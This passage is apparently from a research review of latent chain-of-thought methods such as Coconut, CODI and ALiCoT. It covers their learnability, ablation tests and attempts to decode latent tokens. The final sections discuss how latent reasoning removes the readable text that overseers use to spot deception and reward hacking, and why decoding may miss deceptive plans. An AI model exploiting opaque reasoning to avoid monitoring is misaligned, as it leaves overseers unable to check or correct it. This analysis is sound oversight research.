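Selective compression shows which tokens are risky to replace, but not why a computed result is harder to skip than a phrase. Lack of space in the vector is an unlikely reason. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that a written token can carry at most log₂ V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. For GPT-2, that is under 16 bits. Its vectors have 768 entries, so even with one reliable bit per entry, a latent token could hold as much information as about 49 written ones.

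Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, attribute the difficulty to training. They define an order-r interaction as one in which a result depends on r inputs jointly but is independent of any smaller subset of them. In an order-4 interaction, knowing any three of the four inputs gives no information about the result.

The main example is parity. Each input is +1 or −1 at random, and the answer is the product of certain inputs. The model has to identify which ones. Suppose the relevant inputs are −1, +1, −1 and −1, so the answer is −1. Someone who knows only the first three can't tell whether the answer is +1 or −1, because the last input could flip it.

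A written chain can break this into smaller problems. The model first writes that the product of the first pair is −1 and that of the second pair is +1, then multiplies the two results. Each step is an order-2 interaction. If the model skips the pair products and nothing else supplies them, it has to learn the order-4 interaction directly.

The spoons problem has a similar but less extreme structure. The answer depends on 21, 7 and 5 together, and writing down the intermediate result, 3, leaves a final step with just two numbers. Unlike in parity, each number is a partial clue by itself. A higher price for the set suggests a higher answer whatever the other numbers are, so a model can improve gradually without the intermediate result.

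### How many examples a skipped step requires

At the start of training, the model in this theory spreads its attention evenly over the m tokens in its context. Each token gets a weight of about 1/m, so the combined effect of any particular group shrinks rapidly with the size of the group. Li and colleagues calculate how strongly training pushes the model to attend to a token that belongs to an order-r interaction:

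signal ∝ 1 / m^r

Chance patterns in the training data also push the weights around. With n training examples, and leaving out a logarithmic factor, the noise is at most about

noise ∝ 1 / (m√n)

For the signal to exceed this noise, √n has to be larger than m^(r−1), which gives

examples needed ∝ m^(2(r−1))

For a context of 20 tokens, ignoring constants, the numbers are as follows.

| Order of interaction | Signal strength | Examples needed |
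|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/400 | 400 |
| 3 | 1/8,000 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 1/160,000 | 64 million |

With 20 tokens, going from order 2 to order 4 makes the signal 400 times weaker and multiplies the number of examples needed by 160,000. Compression also shortens the context, which reduces the number of examples needed, but not nearly enough to offset this increase. Order 4 with ten tokens would still need a million examples, compared with 400 for order 2 with 20.

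The theory describes a very simple model with one single-head attention layer, attention that depends only on position, and a fixed function suited to parity in place of an ordinary feedforward layer. A pretrained model with many layers can already do a good deal of arithmetic and doesn't start from uniform attention. The noise formula also gives an upper limit, so the calculation shows more directly how many examples are enough than how many are necessary.

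Another condition is that the order of the interaction rises only if the latent tokens fail to encode the intermediate results. A latent token that held the product of a pair would work as well as the written token. The theory therefore describes how hard it is to learn without those results, but doesn't prove that latent tokens can't contain them.

Li and colleagues apply it to the two kinds of latent token that other methods use. A fixed, learned token is the same for every question, so its input can't supply a missing result. A hidden state fed back as input, as in Coconut, depends on the question, but it mixes information from the whole context, which makes the useful combination hard to separate from the rest.

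### Lookups and calculations

Skipping a step doesn't always raise the order of an interaction. For example, a question might ask which continent the Louvre is on. A written chain would go from the Louvre to Paris, then to France, then to Europe, with each step depending only on the one before. A model that skips the middle steps has to learn a single association between the Louvre and Europe, which is no more complex than any of the steps in the chain.

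Li and colleagues therefore expect everyday knowledge to compress better than mathematics. They tested this by measuring how often combinations of words in a question occur with particular answers. Larger combinations added little information beyond what smaller ones gave in commonsense data such as StrategyQA, but added more in mathematical data such as GSM8K. The measure is rough because many combinations are rare and Li and colleagues had to sample the larger ones more thinly.

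SynLat's results fit this prediction poorly. On StrategyQA, full chains raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 64.8% to 75.4%. At the highest compression level, the model scored 68.7%, keeping 37% of that gain. On MATH-500 it kept 63% of the gain, with a larger reduction in length. Compression lost fewer points on StrategyQA partly because full chains had gained fewer there. SynLat's symbols aren't latent tokens, so this doesn't refute the theory. But comparing accuracy alone can make commonsense reasoning look more compressible than it is.

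### NatBool-DAG and its shortcuts

To test the theory without such confusions, Li and colleagues built NatBool-DAG, a set of logic problems in which the answer is supposed to depend on every step. Each problem is a short story that gives some true or false facts and rules connecting them with AND, OR, XOR or NOT. The problems require three to ten steps, and the training set has about 9,600 of them.

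The sample problem in the paper doesn't meet this standard. It gives seven lab results and eight rules for deciding whether a patient needs urgent surgery. The patient needs surgery if either of two conditions holds, but each holds only if a third condition contradicts itself. That can't happen, so the answer is "False" whatever the lab results are. The problem supposedly has a depth of seven, but a model can solve it from three of the rules.

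If such cases are common, the benchmark has shortcuts of the kind it was built to exclude. The scores also suggest shortcuts. Qwen3 0.6B with fixed tokens and no written steps got 68.6% of the three-step problems right and 70.6% of the ten-step ones. If each skipped step made learning exponentially harder, accuracy on the ten-step problems should have fallen towards 50%, which is roughly chance. However, the longest problems had four times as many training examples as the shortest, which may hide some of the effect.

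### ALiCoT

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to train the hidden tokens on the missing results. Their method, ALiCoT (Aligned Implicit Chain-of-Thought), gives the model 20 extra tokens that are the same for every question, like pause tokens. The loss has a term for the answer and a term for alignment:

loss = answer loss + 0.5 × (1 − cosine similarity)

The alignment term pushes the model's internal state at each extra token to point in the same direction as its representation of the corresponding written step. It doesn't constrain the state's magnitude, unlike CCoT, which requires every entry to match.

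The clearest support comes from parity with 16 inputs. As the model skipped more reasoning steps, it needed up to 314,000 training steps to reach perfect accuracy with fixed tokens and no alignment, but at most 33,400 with alignment. Alignment in this test used a classifier to predict the intermediate results from the extra tokens, so training supplied exactly the information that, according to the theory, is otherwise missing.

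On NatBool-DAG, written chains scored 100% on every model. The table compares fixed tokens with and without alignment.

| Model | Without alignment | ALiCoT | ALiCoT, three steps | ALiCoT, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.4% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.9% | 95.0% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 94.3% | 100% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 65.9% | 74.0% |
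| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.3% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 81.4% |

Alignment helps considerably on the Qwen models. The Llama results are less reliable. ALiCoT's scores on the smaller Llama are identical to the unaligned tokens' scores on the larger one at all eight depths, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error. Li and colleagues describe ALiCoT's performance as comparable to that of written chains, which is reasonable for the two largest Qwen models but not for the others.

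Alignment does not contribute to ALiCoT's reported 54.4-times speed-up, since fixed tokens without alignment are exactly as fast. The speed-up is the same to two decimal places on the 0.6B and 4B Qwen models, which suggests it is a ratio of output lengths rather than a measurement of time. Because the extra tokens are fixed in advance, they add width but not the sequential depth of true latent tokens, and ALiCoT's results may not carry over to longer calculations.

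### Training from the answer alone

Other theoretical work also supports the view that latent reasoning is limited more by learning than by what it can express. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier proofs show that a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, can carry out any deterministic computation that a written chain can, in the same number of passes. Suitable weights therefore exist. But using the same number of passes isn't compression, so these proofs don't show that a fifth as many would be enough.

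Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug with six latent tokens and a loss on the answer alone. The model did no better than one with no chain of thought. The training signal fell mostly on the first latent token, and very little reached the other five. Shen and colleagues had worried that the signal would instead fade before it reached the first token.

The training signal reached each new latent token when the latent tokens also had to predict the next written step, as in Coconut's staged training. This fits Li and colleagues' account, because each latent token then has a nearby target instead of a distant one. Chen and colleagues also found it important to reset the optimizer at each stage. The optimizer keeps a running average of past updates, and without a reset, the old averages weakened the changes that the new latent tokens required.

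The two papers disagree about the best form of supervision. ALiCoT pulls the model's internal state towards a fixed direction for each step. Chen and colleagues found that matching a vector in this way can make the latent tokens too alike and reduce the information they hold. They prefer a decoder that reconstructs the written step, like the one in SIM-CoT. Their experiments and those on NatBool-DAG use different tasks and models, so neither result establishes which form of supervision is better.

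Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) claim to prove in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* that latent reasoning requires a staged curriculum. Their proof assumes that without stages, the model learns from latent tokens that are worse than the ideal ones by a fixed margin, which is most of the conclusion. The claim also conflicts with CODI, which almost matches written chains on GPT-2 without removing steps in stages. Some guidance from the written chain seems to be necessary, but it doesn't have to come from a staged curriculum.

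### Small errors and exact numbers

Zou and colleagues also analyse errors that arise after training, when the model runs on its own latent tokens. As in CCoT, small errors carry over from one latent token to the next, whereas picking a word removes them. If each step adds random noise of size s and multiplies existing errors by L, the expected squared error after M steps is

squared error = s² × (1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L^(2(M−1)))

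With six steps, the squared error is about 3.8 times that of a single step if L is 0.9, and about 10 times if L is 1.1. With 20 steps, these figures become about 5 and 211. Long latent chains are therefore safe only if each step tends to shrink earlier errors.

Zou and colleagues state this as an exact result, but their L is the most that a step can magnify an error, so the formula gives an upper limit. They also assume each latent token depends only on the previous one. A real model can attend to the question again at every step, which may let it correct earlier errors.

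Adding random noise to GPT-2's internal states did not lower accuracy with written chains until the noise was strong enough to change the chosen words. Accuracy then fell sharply. Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K, by contrast, began to fall with the smallest amounts of noise.

The same noise did much less damage on ProsQA. According to Zou and colleagues, this is because the final state in arithmetic has to fall within a narrow region to produce the right number, while a logic problem can tolerate a less exact state. A simpler possible explanation is that Coconut's fed-back vectors contain little that the model needs on ProsQA, since fixed tokens do almost as well there. Noise would then have little to damage.

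## Whether the latent tokens carry the reasoning and can be read

Suppose CODI generates six latent tokens for the spoons problem and then answers 15. It might have given the same answer without them. Even if it needed them, they may not contain the 3 that a written chain would show as the price of one spoon. And if one of them does, a person who doesn't already know the solution may be unable to find it. Researchers have tested these three possibilities, mostly by removing or altering latent tokens and by translating them back into words.

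### Answering with the latent tokens removed

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut, CODI, SIM-CoT and CoLaR models and varied the number of latent tokens at test time. CoLaR normally varies how many latent tokens it generates, so they fixed the number and inserted the token that starts the answer. With no latent tokens, CODI on Llama 3.2 1B solved about 30% of GSM8K, compared with 55.6% normally. CoLaR's accuracy fell from about 25% to almost zero.

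Without its latent tokens, CODI scores 30%, about the same as the direct-answer baseline for this model (29–31%), which never had any. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign that CODI uses shortcuts, reaching answers from the question without the latent tokens, but those tokens may still account for the other 25 points CODI scores when it has them. The test also doesn't show how CODI solves the easier 30% when its latent tokens are present, since a model can have two ways to reach the same answer.

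CoLaR's collapse is also ambiguous. Cui and colleagues attribute it to CoLaR's stronger supervision, which makes the model put real information into its latent tokens. But a model that had lost only that information should still solve some easy problems directly. CoLaR's training always puts latent tokens between the question and the answer, so part of the collapse may come from a kind of input that was absent from training. CODI may have done better because it also trains on written chains, with no latent tokens before the answer. Its answers also start with "The answer is:", which probably followed many questions in the base model's training data.

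*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) runs the same kind of test on GPT-2 with two extra versions of Coconut. One replaces the fed-back vectors with fixed, learned tokens, and the other mixes the stages of training.

| Training method | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, latent tokens removed | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, latent tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
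| Coconut with mixed stages | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| Fixed tokens | 26.4% | 21.4% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

On GSM8K, Coconut without its latent tokens scores well below the 16.5% that Hao and colleagues' GPT-2 got by answering directly, so removing the tokens must do more harm than just taking away information. The mixed version gains eight points without its latent tokens. Its training probably included examples with most or all of the chain in text, so the model may have gone back to writing its steps. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues report for written chains.

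Removing the latent tokens changes almost nothing for most of these models on the logic puzzles of ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the same with Coconut and CODI on ProsQA and a similar set, PrOntoQA. When they ended latent reasoning early, the models rarely needed any latent tokens to reach their usual answer, whereas models with written chains needed 47–98% of their reasoning. In models that could also answer directly, direct answers scored within 0.4 points of latent ones on both sets. The advantage of latent reasoning on these puzzles therefore seems to come from the training.

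Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained such multi-mode models for four combinations of method and base model. On GSM8K, only CODI on GPT-2 did clearly better with latent tokens than with direct answers, by 5.9 points. Yet ordinary CODI and Coconut models lose a lot of accuracy without their latent tokens. They may depend on these tokens partly because they get little or no practice at answering directly, which would reconcile the two findings.

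### Corrupting the latent tokens with noise

Cui and colleagues also kept the latent tokens but added very strong random noise just before the answer. The table shows GSM8K accuracy before and after they added the noise.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B, before | Llama 3.2 1B, after | GPT-2, before | GPT-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0% | 20.6% | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| CODI | 55.6% | 27.5% | 43.6% | 8.9% |
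| SIM-CoT | 56.0% | 10.1% | 42.2% | 7.1% |
| CoLaR | 25.2% | 3.3% | 18.4% | 2.8% |
| Written chain | 61.7% | 0.03% | 43.6% | 0.08% |

The paper's text gives Coconut's starting accuracy on Llama as about 34%, but its table lists that figure for GPT-2. Coconut on Llama keeps more than half of its accuracy whichever starting figure is used.

The Llama results support the paper's argument that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts, since SIM-CoT and CoLaR lose a larger share of their accuracy than Coconut and CODI. The GPT-2 results don't support it, since Coconut keeps 11% of its original accuracy, the smallest share of any latent method, although its latent tokens aren't directly supervised.

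The noise may also be strong enough to break the model rather than just erase information. On Llama, a typical noise vector is about 100 times as long as a latent token. Adding noise to a single token of a written chain reduced accuracy to almost zero, even though the rest of the chain was intact. On ProsQA, the written-chain model fell to 0.4%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it had evidently stopped giving usable answers. The noise hits the last written token before the answer, so it may directly disrupt the prediction of the next word, whereas latent methods have a marker between the corrupted vector and the answer.

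In a chess model, the effect of corrupting the latent tokens depended on how they were corrupted. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose moves after latent reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, after which 61% of its moves were legal. Replacing the latent tokens with a fixed vector, or with noise of a normal size, had no detectable effect, and removing them slightly hurt performance. Setting them to exactly zero cut the share of legal moves to 9%.

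A fixed vector contains no more information about the board than a zero vector does, so the collapse with zeros can't come from losing the content of the latent tokens. The zeros must have disrupted the model in some other way. This is a study of one model by an independent researcher, and choosing a legal move may need little step-by-step reasoning. Still, it shows that a large drop in accuracy is poor evidence that a model depends on its latent tokens, unless a milder corruption also causes a large drop.

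### Coconut's latent tokens as placeholders

Zhang and colleagues swapped latent tokens between questions, which avoided extreme inputs. They fine-tuned four models with seven or eight billion parameters on logic problems and tested them on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. When Llama 3 8B received Coconut's latent tokens from a different question, its accuracy stayed at 61% and 18% of its answers changed. With a written chain of thought from a different question, its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% and 53% of its answers changed. The other three models showed the same contrast.

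They conclude that Coconut's latent tokens are placeholders that contain little reasoning. This is a fair reading of these models, but the choice of tasks made that result likely. The models were trained on PrOntoQA, where Coconut models can usually answer without any latent tokens, and even written chains of thought add little on MMLU. The swaps don't show whether latent tokens would matter for a model trained on arithmetic.

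Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns misleading patterns in its training data. For MMLU, they arranged the training questions so that option C was correct about 75% of the time. After this training, about 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with about 30% after normal training. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, they trained the model with added passages containing extra information about the correct answer. The model then scored almost 100% when the added passage favoured the right answer, 13% without a passage, and nearly zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

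These results show that Coconut does not protect a model from biased data. They are weaker evidence that latent tokens cause the problem, because the comparison lacks a model trained on the same biased data with written chains throughout. Zhang and colleagues point out that the HotpotQA errors jumped after the first epoch, when latent tokens first appeared, but by then the model had also seen the biased data one more time.

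### Tracing the effect of individual latent tokens

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) set one latent token at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI. This changed 10–20% of answers or more on GSM8K in several models, but mostly under 10% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. The middle tokens often mattered most. The effects were smaller in stronger base models, perhaps because those models can work out more from the question alone. These figures may overstate how much information each latent token supplies, since the chess model collapsed under zeros for reasons unrelated to content.

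The same study also tracked how each change affected the rest of the sequence. Changing a step in a written chain mainly affected the next step, but in latent sequences the effect often skipped intermediate tokens. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early token to the last. Reading the tokens in order, like the lines of a written solution, may therefore give a wrong idea of how the model reached its answer.

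Aswal and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that latent tokens matter in arithmetic. They took two problems with different answers, ran the model on the second, and replaced its hidden states at chosen positions with those from the first. They then measured how far this restored the model's output for the first problem:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the first problem's output after the transplant / distance before it)

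A score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On ProsQA, transplanting the states at the latent tokens recovered nothing. On GSM8K, transplanting the states at all the latent positions together recovered more than any other transplant for Coconut and CODI, even though the question still came from the other problem. The model itself produces the transplanted states, so unfamiliar inputs are a less likely explanation for these results than for those of the tests with zeros or extreme noise.

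Transplants had much less effect in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, June 2026), which studied Coconut and CODI on models of three to eight billion parameters.

| Change to the reasoning | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first latent token | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early latent token towards an answer | 21.5% |
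| Adjust an early latent token to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace the latent tokens with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace the written chain with one from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues say that the early latent tokens are critical to the answer and that transplanting a latent sequence transfers its reasoning plan. The figures don't support either claim well. Almost nine out of ten answers stayed the same when every latent token was removed, and keeping the first one preserved only another two in a hundred. After a transplant, the output moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, about what chance would give if the shift were equally likely to go either way.

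The targeted edits changed more answers than complete removal did. This shows that a well-chosen change to an input vector can push a model towards an answer, but not that the original vector contained the reasoning behind the answer. Editing a vector at a position with no reasoning in it, such as a fixed token, would have been a useful control.

The edits also raised accuracy slightly. The largest gain on GSM8K was 1.8 points, from 50.4% to 52.2% for Coconut on Qwen3 8B. The paper describes that edit as adjusting the vector to make the correct answer more likely, which requires already knowing the answer.

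The two transplant studies may have different results because they used different models. GPT-2 can solve few of these problems directly, so it may rely more on the latent tokens. An eight-billion-parameter model can work out more from the question alone, which would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that stronger base models are less sensitive.

### Finding intermediate results

Researchers usually inspect a latent token by passing it through the output head and listing the most likely words. They call this a logit lens, especially when they apply it to the model's middle layers. *CODI* and *Do Latent Tokens Think?* disagreed about whether such readings reveal reasoning, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe later tested this on a large scale.

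In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40 and 30+40=70. When GPT-2 solved this with Coconut, 30, 40 and 70 were each the most likely word at a different point in the latent sequence.

They then wrote a program that searches the latent tokens for known solutions. It starts at the final answer and works backwards, checking that each number appears among the ten most likely words at an earlier latent token. For GPT-2 with Coconut, it found the standard solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. The share rose to 65% when any of several valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers directly from the question.

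For Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B and for both CODI models, the last of these figures was 65–71%, but dropped to 8–17% when every number had to come from the latent tokens. These models seem to store results in the latent tokens and look up the other numbers in the question. The program still found a valid solution in 24–36% of the problems that the models answered incorrectly.

As a check, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five unrelated problems of the same length and found at least one only 2–8% of the time, so ten words per latent token are not enough to match just any solution. But this control is easy to pass, because an unrelated solution rarely shares its numbers with the question or ends in the right answer. Wrong calculations that use the question's own numbers would be harder to tell apart from the real solution.

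*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gives a similar result under more controlled conditions. It trained CODI on problems that apply a polynomial rule several times, so every intermediate value is known. As in school arithmetic, an intermediate value could be read during latent reasoning, but according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the study found such values only in problems with fewer than three steps.

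However, finding a number in a latent token doesn't show that latent reasoning put it there. Aswal and colleagues read models without latent reasoning in the same way. GPT-2 with fixed tokens, which doesn't feed any hidden states back, matched steps of the written solution more often than CODI did. A model trained only on written chains showed the same alternation between meaningful and apparently meaningless positions that earlier work had found in CODI. The original GPT-2 showed almost none of this, so some kind of training on worked solutions is probably responsible.

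A latent token's position was also a poor guide to which written step it represented. In every model, the match between the nth latent token and the nth written step became much weaker later in the sequence. The tokens may hold real intermediate results, but they don't hold them neatly in step order.

### Several solutions at once

Hao and colleagues proposed that a latent token, unlike a written step, can keep several possible next steps open. They compared this to breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one depth before going deeper. On ProsQA, probability seemed to start out spread over several branches and then concentrate on the right one.

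Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed tokens, whose inputs can't carry a search from one latent token to the next. The pattern reversed when they mixed the training stages, even though that model still fed its hidden states back. The order of training therefore seems to affect this pattern more than the feedback does.

Cui and colleagues looked for parallel search in arithmetic. They had a modified Coconut model do the first few steps in latent tokens and write the rest, and they sampled 100 completions for each problem. After one latent step, the completions gave an average of 28 different final answers, compared with nine after one written step. After five steps, the averages were 16 with latent steps and 1.4 with written ones.

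Latent tokens therefore leave more possibilities open, but a breadth-first search should add candidates as it goes deeper, and here the number of candidates fell. After five latent steps, at least one completion was right for more problems than after five written steps (69.1% compared with 44.1%), but the most common answer was right for fewer (39.4% compared with 43.6%). A model that was simply less sure of its calculation would produce much the same results.

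### Decoding a solution nobody has written down

An overseer usually has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that starts from the latent tokens alone. It takes the most likely whole number at each latent token as the result of a step, then lists the calculations that could have produced that number from earlier results and the numbers in the question.

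The program chooses between these calculations by changing the question. In the spoons problem, a latent token that is read as 3 might represent 21/7. If so, raising the price of the set from $21 to $28 should change the reading to 4. The program makes three such changes for each step and counts how often the reading changes as predicted.

They tested this on 460 suitable GSM8K problems. For GPT-2 with Coconut, the method found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of the three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. Its success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong. It was also up to 49 points lower for Llama 3.2 1B with Coconut than for GPT-2, even though Llama is the more capable model.

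These checks are more convincing than finding a number in a list, because they show that a latent token changes with the question as a particular calculation would. But they don't establish that the answer depends on that token. Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence on known solutions correlational, and don't claim that the model uses the solutions they recover with the second method.

CoLaR's latent tokens should in principle be easier to read, because training pushes each one towards a sum of word embeddings. Tan and colleagues look up the words whose embeddings are closest to each latent token, but only in a case study. Even a perfect reading would not recover the order of the words in each sum, and after reinforcement learning on MATH there may be too few latent tokens to spell out the chain of thought.

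Cheng and Van Durme suggested that CCoT's latent tokens could be decoded into written reasoning afterwards. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Aswal and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues all studied Coconut and CODI instead, so the suggestion seems untested. Recovering the reasoning would probably require a specially trained decoder, because the output head would predict the next word from a state copied from a comma or an article.

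*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) uses a different method and comes closest to producing latent tokens that carry the reasoning and can be read. It trains an autoencoder to compress a chain of equations into eight vectors and rebuild the chain from them. In the paper's standard setting, the autoencoder rebuilds 96.8% of unseen chains exactly. A language model then learns to generate such vectors from the question, starting with random noise and refining all eight together. The language model answers from these vectors, and the autoencoder's decoder can turn them into a readable written chain.

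### How a decoded chain can mislead

In that standard setting, the decoded chains reached the right answer on 53.2% of GSM8K problems, but the model itself was right on only 47.1%. So on at least 6% of problems, the decoded chain reached the right answer while the model gave a wrong one.

Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder writes one token at a time and can turn a slightly faulty vector into a well-formed chain. It is a language model that has learned what correct solutions look like, so it tends to repair errors that affect the model's own answer. The gap was larger (13.5 points) in a version whose decoder also received the question and wrote full sentences. Such a decoder may be solving part of the problem itself.

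Reading latent tokens without a trained decoder can also mislead. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that a logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. Later layers can overwrite a word the lens shows as likely, and the model can rely on information that never appears among the likely words.

*When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that a classifier could tell from the latent tokens what kind of task the model was doing, yet changing the last latent token had little effect on the text that followed. The model's output probabilities also changed abruptly when it switched from latent tokens to words, whereas they changed smoothly towards the end of a written chain of thought.

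A faithful decoding would need to pass a stricter test. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) proposes that a set of latent tokens can substitute for a piece of written reasoning only if the model gives the same probabilities for what follows after either one. Testing a decoded chain this way would mean replacing the latent tokens with the decoded text and checking that the model continues in the same way. The chain would fail if it led to a right answer when the latent tokens led to a wrong one.

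### What overseers lose and what decoding could restore

People, or another model, can check a written chain for signs of deception before they trust an answer. This evidence is imperfect because models sometimes give reasons that don't match how they reached an answer, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe point to earlier work in which written reasoning exposed reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. Latent tokens remove this text. Aswal and colleagues describe visible reasoning as the main thing available for monitoring, and they list its loss as a safety concern if latent models become larger and act more independently.

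The decoding results offer limited reassurance because they come from small models doing school arithmetic. A program can predict that a 3 should become a 4 when the price in a problem changes, but there is no comparable rule for checking whether a latent token represents a plan to mislead someone. Such a plan would also be harder than a sum to identify from a list of likely words.

Decoding also failed much more often when the model's answer was wrong, which is when an overseer most needs it to work. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a failure to decode could therefore serve as a warning. That could help catch mistakes, but it might miss deception, because a deceptive answer may come from a calculation with no errors. None of these studies tested deception.

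How readable the latent tokens are may also depend on how the model learned. Coconut and CODI both train on written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to read. Reinforcement learning raises a similar concern because it rewards the answer without requiring the latent tokens to stay close to words.

An overseer who could read latent tokens might still be unable to control the model. Zhang and colleagues gave models harmful requests and altered the models' reasoning so that a classifier would label the requests safe. On Llama 3 8B, altering the written chain changed the response as intended in 50% of cases, but altering Coconut's latent tokens did so in only 5%.

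In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called for AI developers to preserve readable reasoning. In 2026, Ouali and colleagues at Samsung included readability among five requirements for a good latent method, specifying that the decoded chain should reflect the reasoning that the answer follows. The gap between decoded and actual answers in their results shows that this is hard to achieve when the text is only a translation made afterwards.

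*CoLT* (Zhu and Sui, 2026) avoids the translation problem by making the text part of the computation. The model compresses one step into the hidden state of a special token, and a small decoder expands it into words. In the spoons problem, the decoder would write 21/7=3, and the main model would read that text before starting the next step. Because the model continues from the decoded words, they can't be just a commentary on its reasoning.

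With Llama 3.2 1B, CoLT scored 45.3% on GSM8K, about four points below the written-chain score that Zhu and Sui take from the CoLaR paper. They count its reasoning as 7.7 tokens instead of 25.6, leaving out the words the small decoder writes. The main model could still reach an answer for reasons the text doesn't mention, as with any written chain, but an overseer would have the same text to check.
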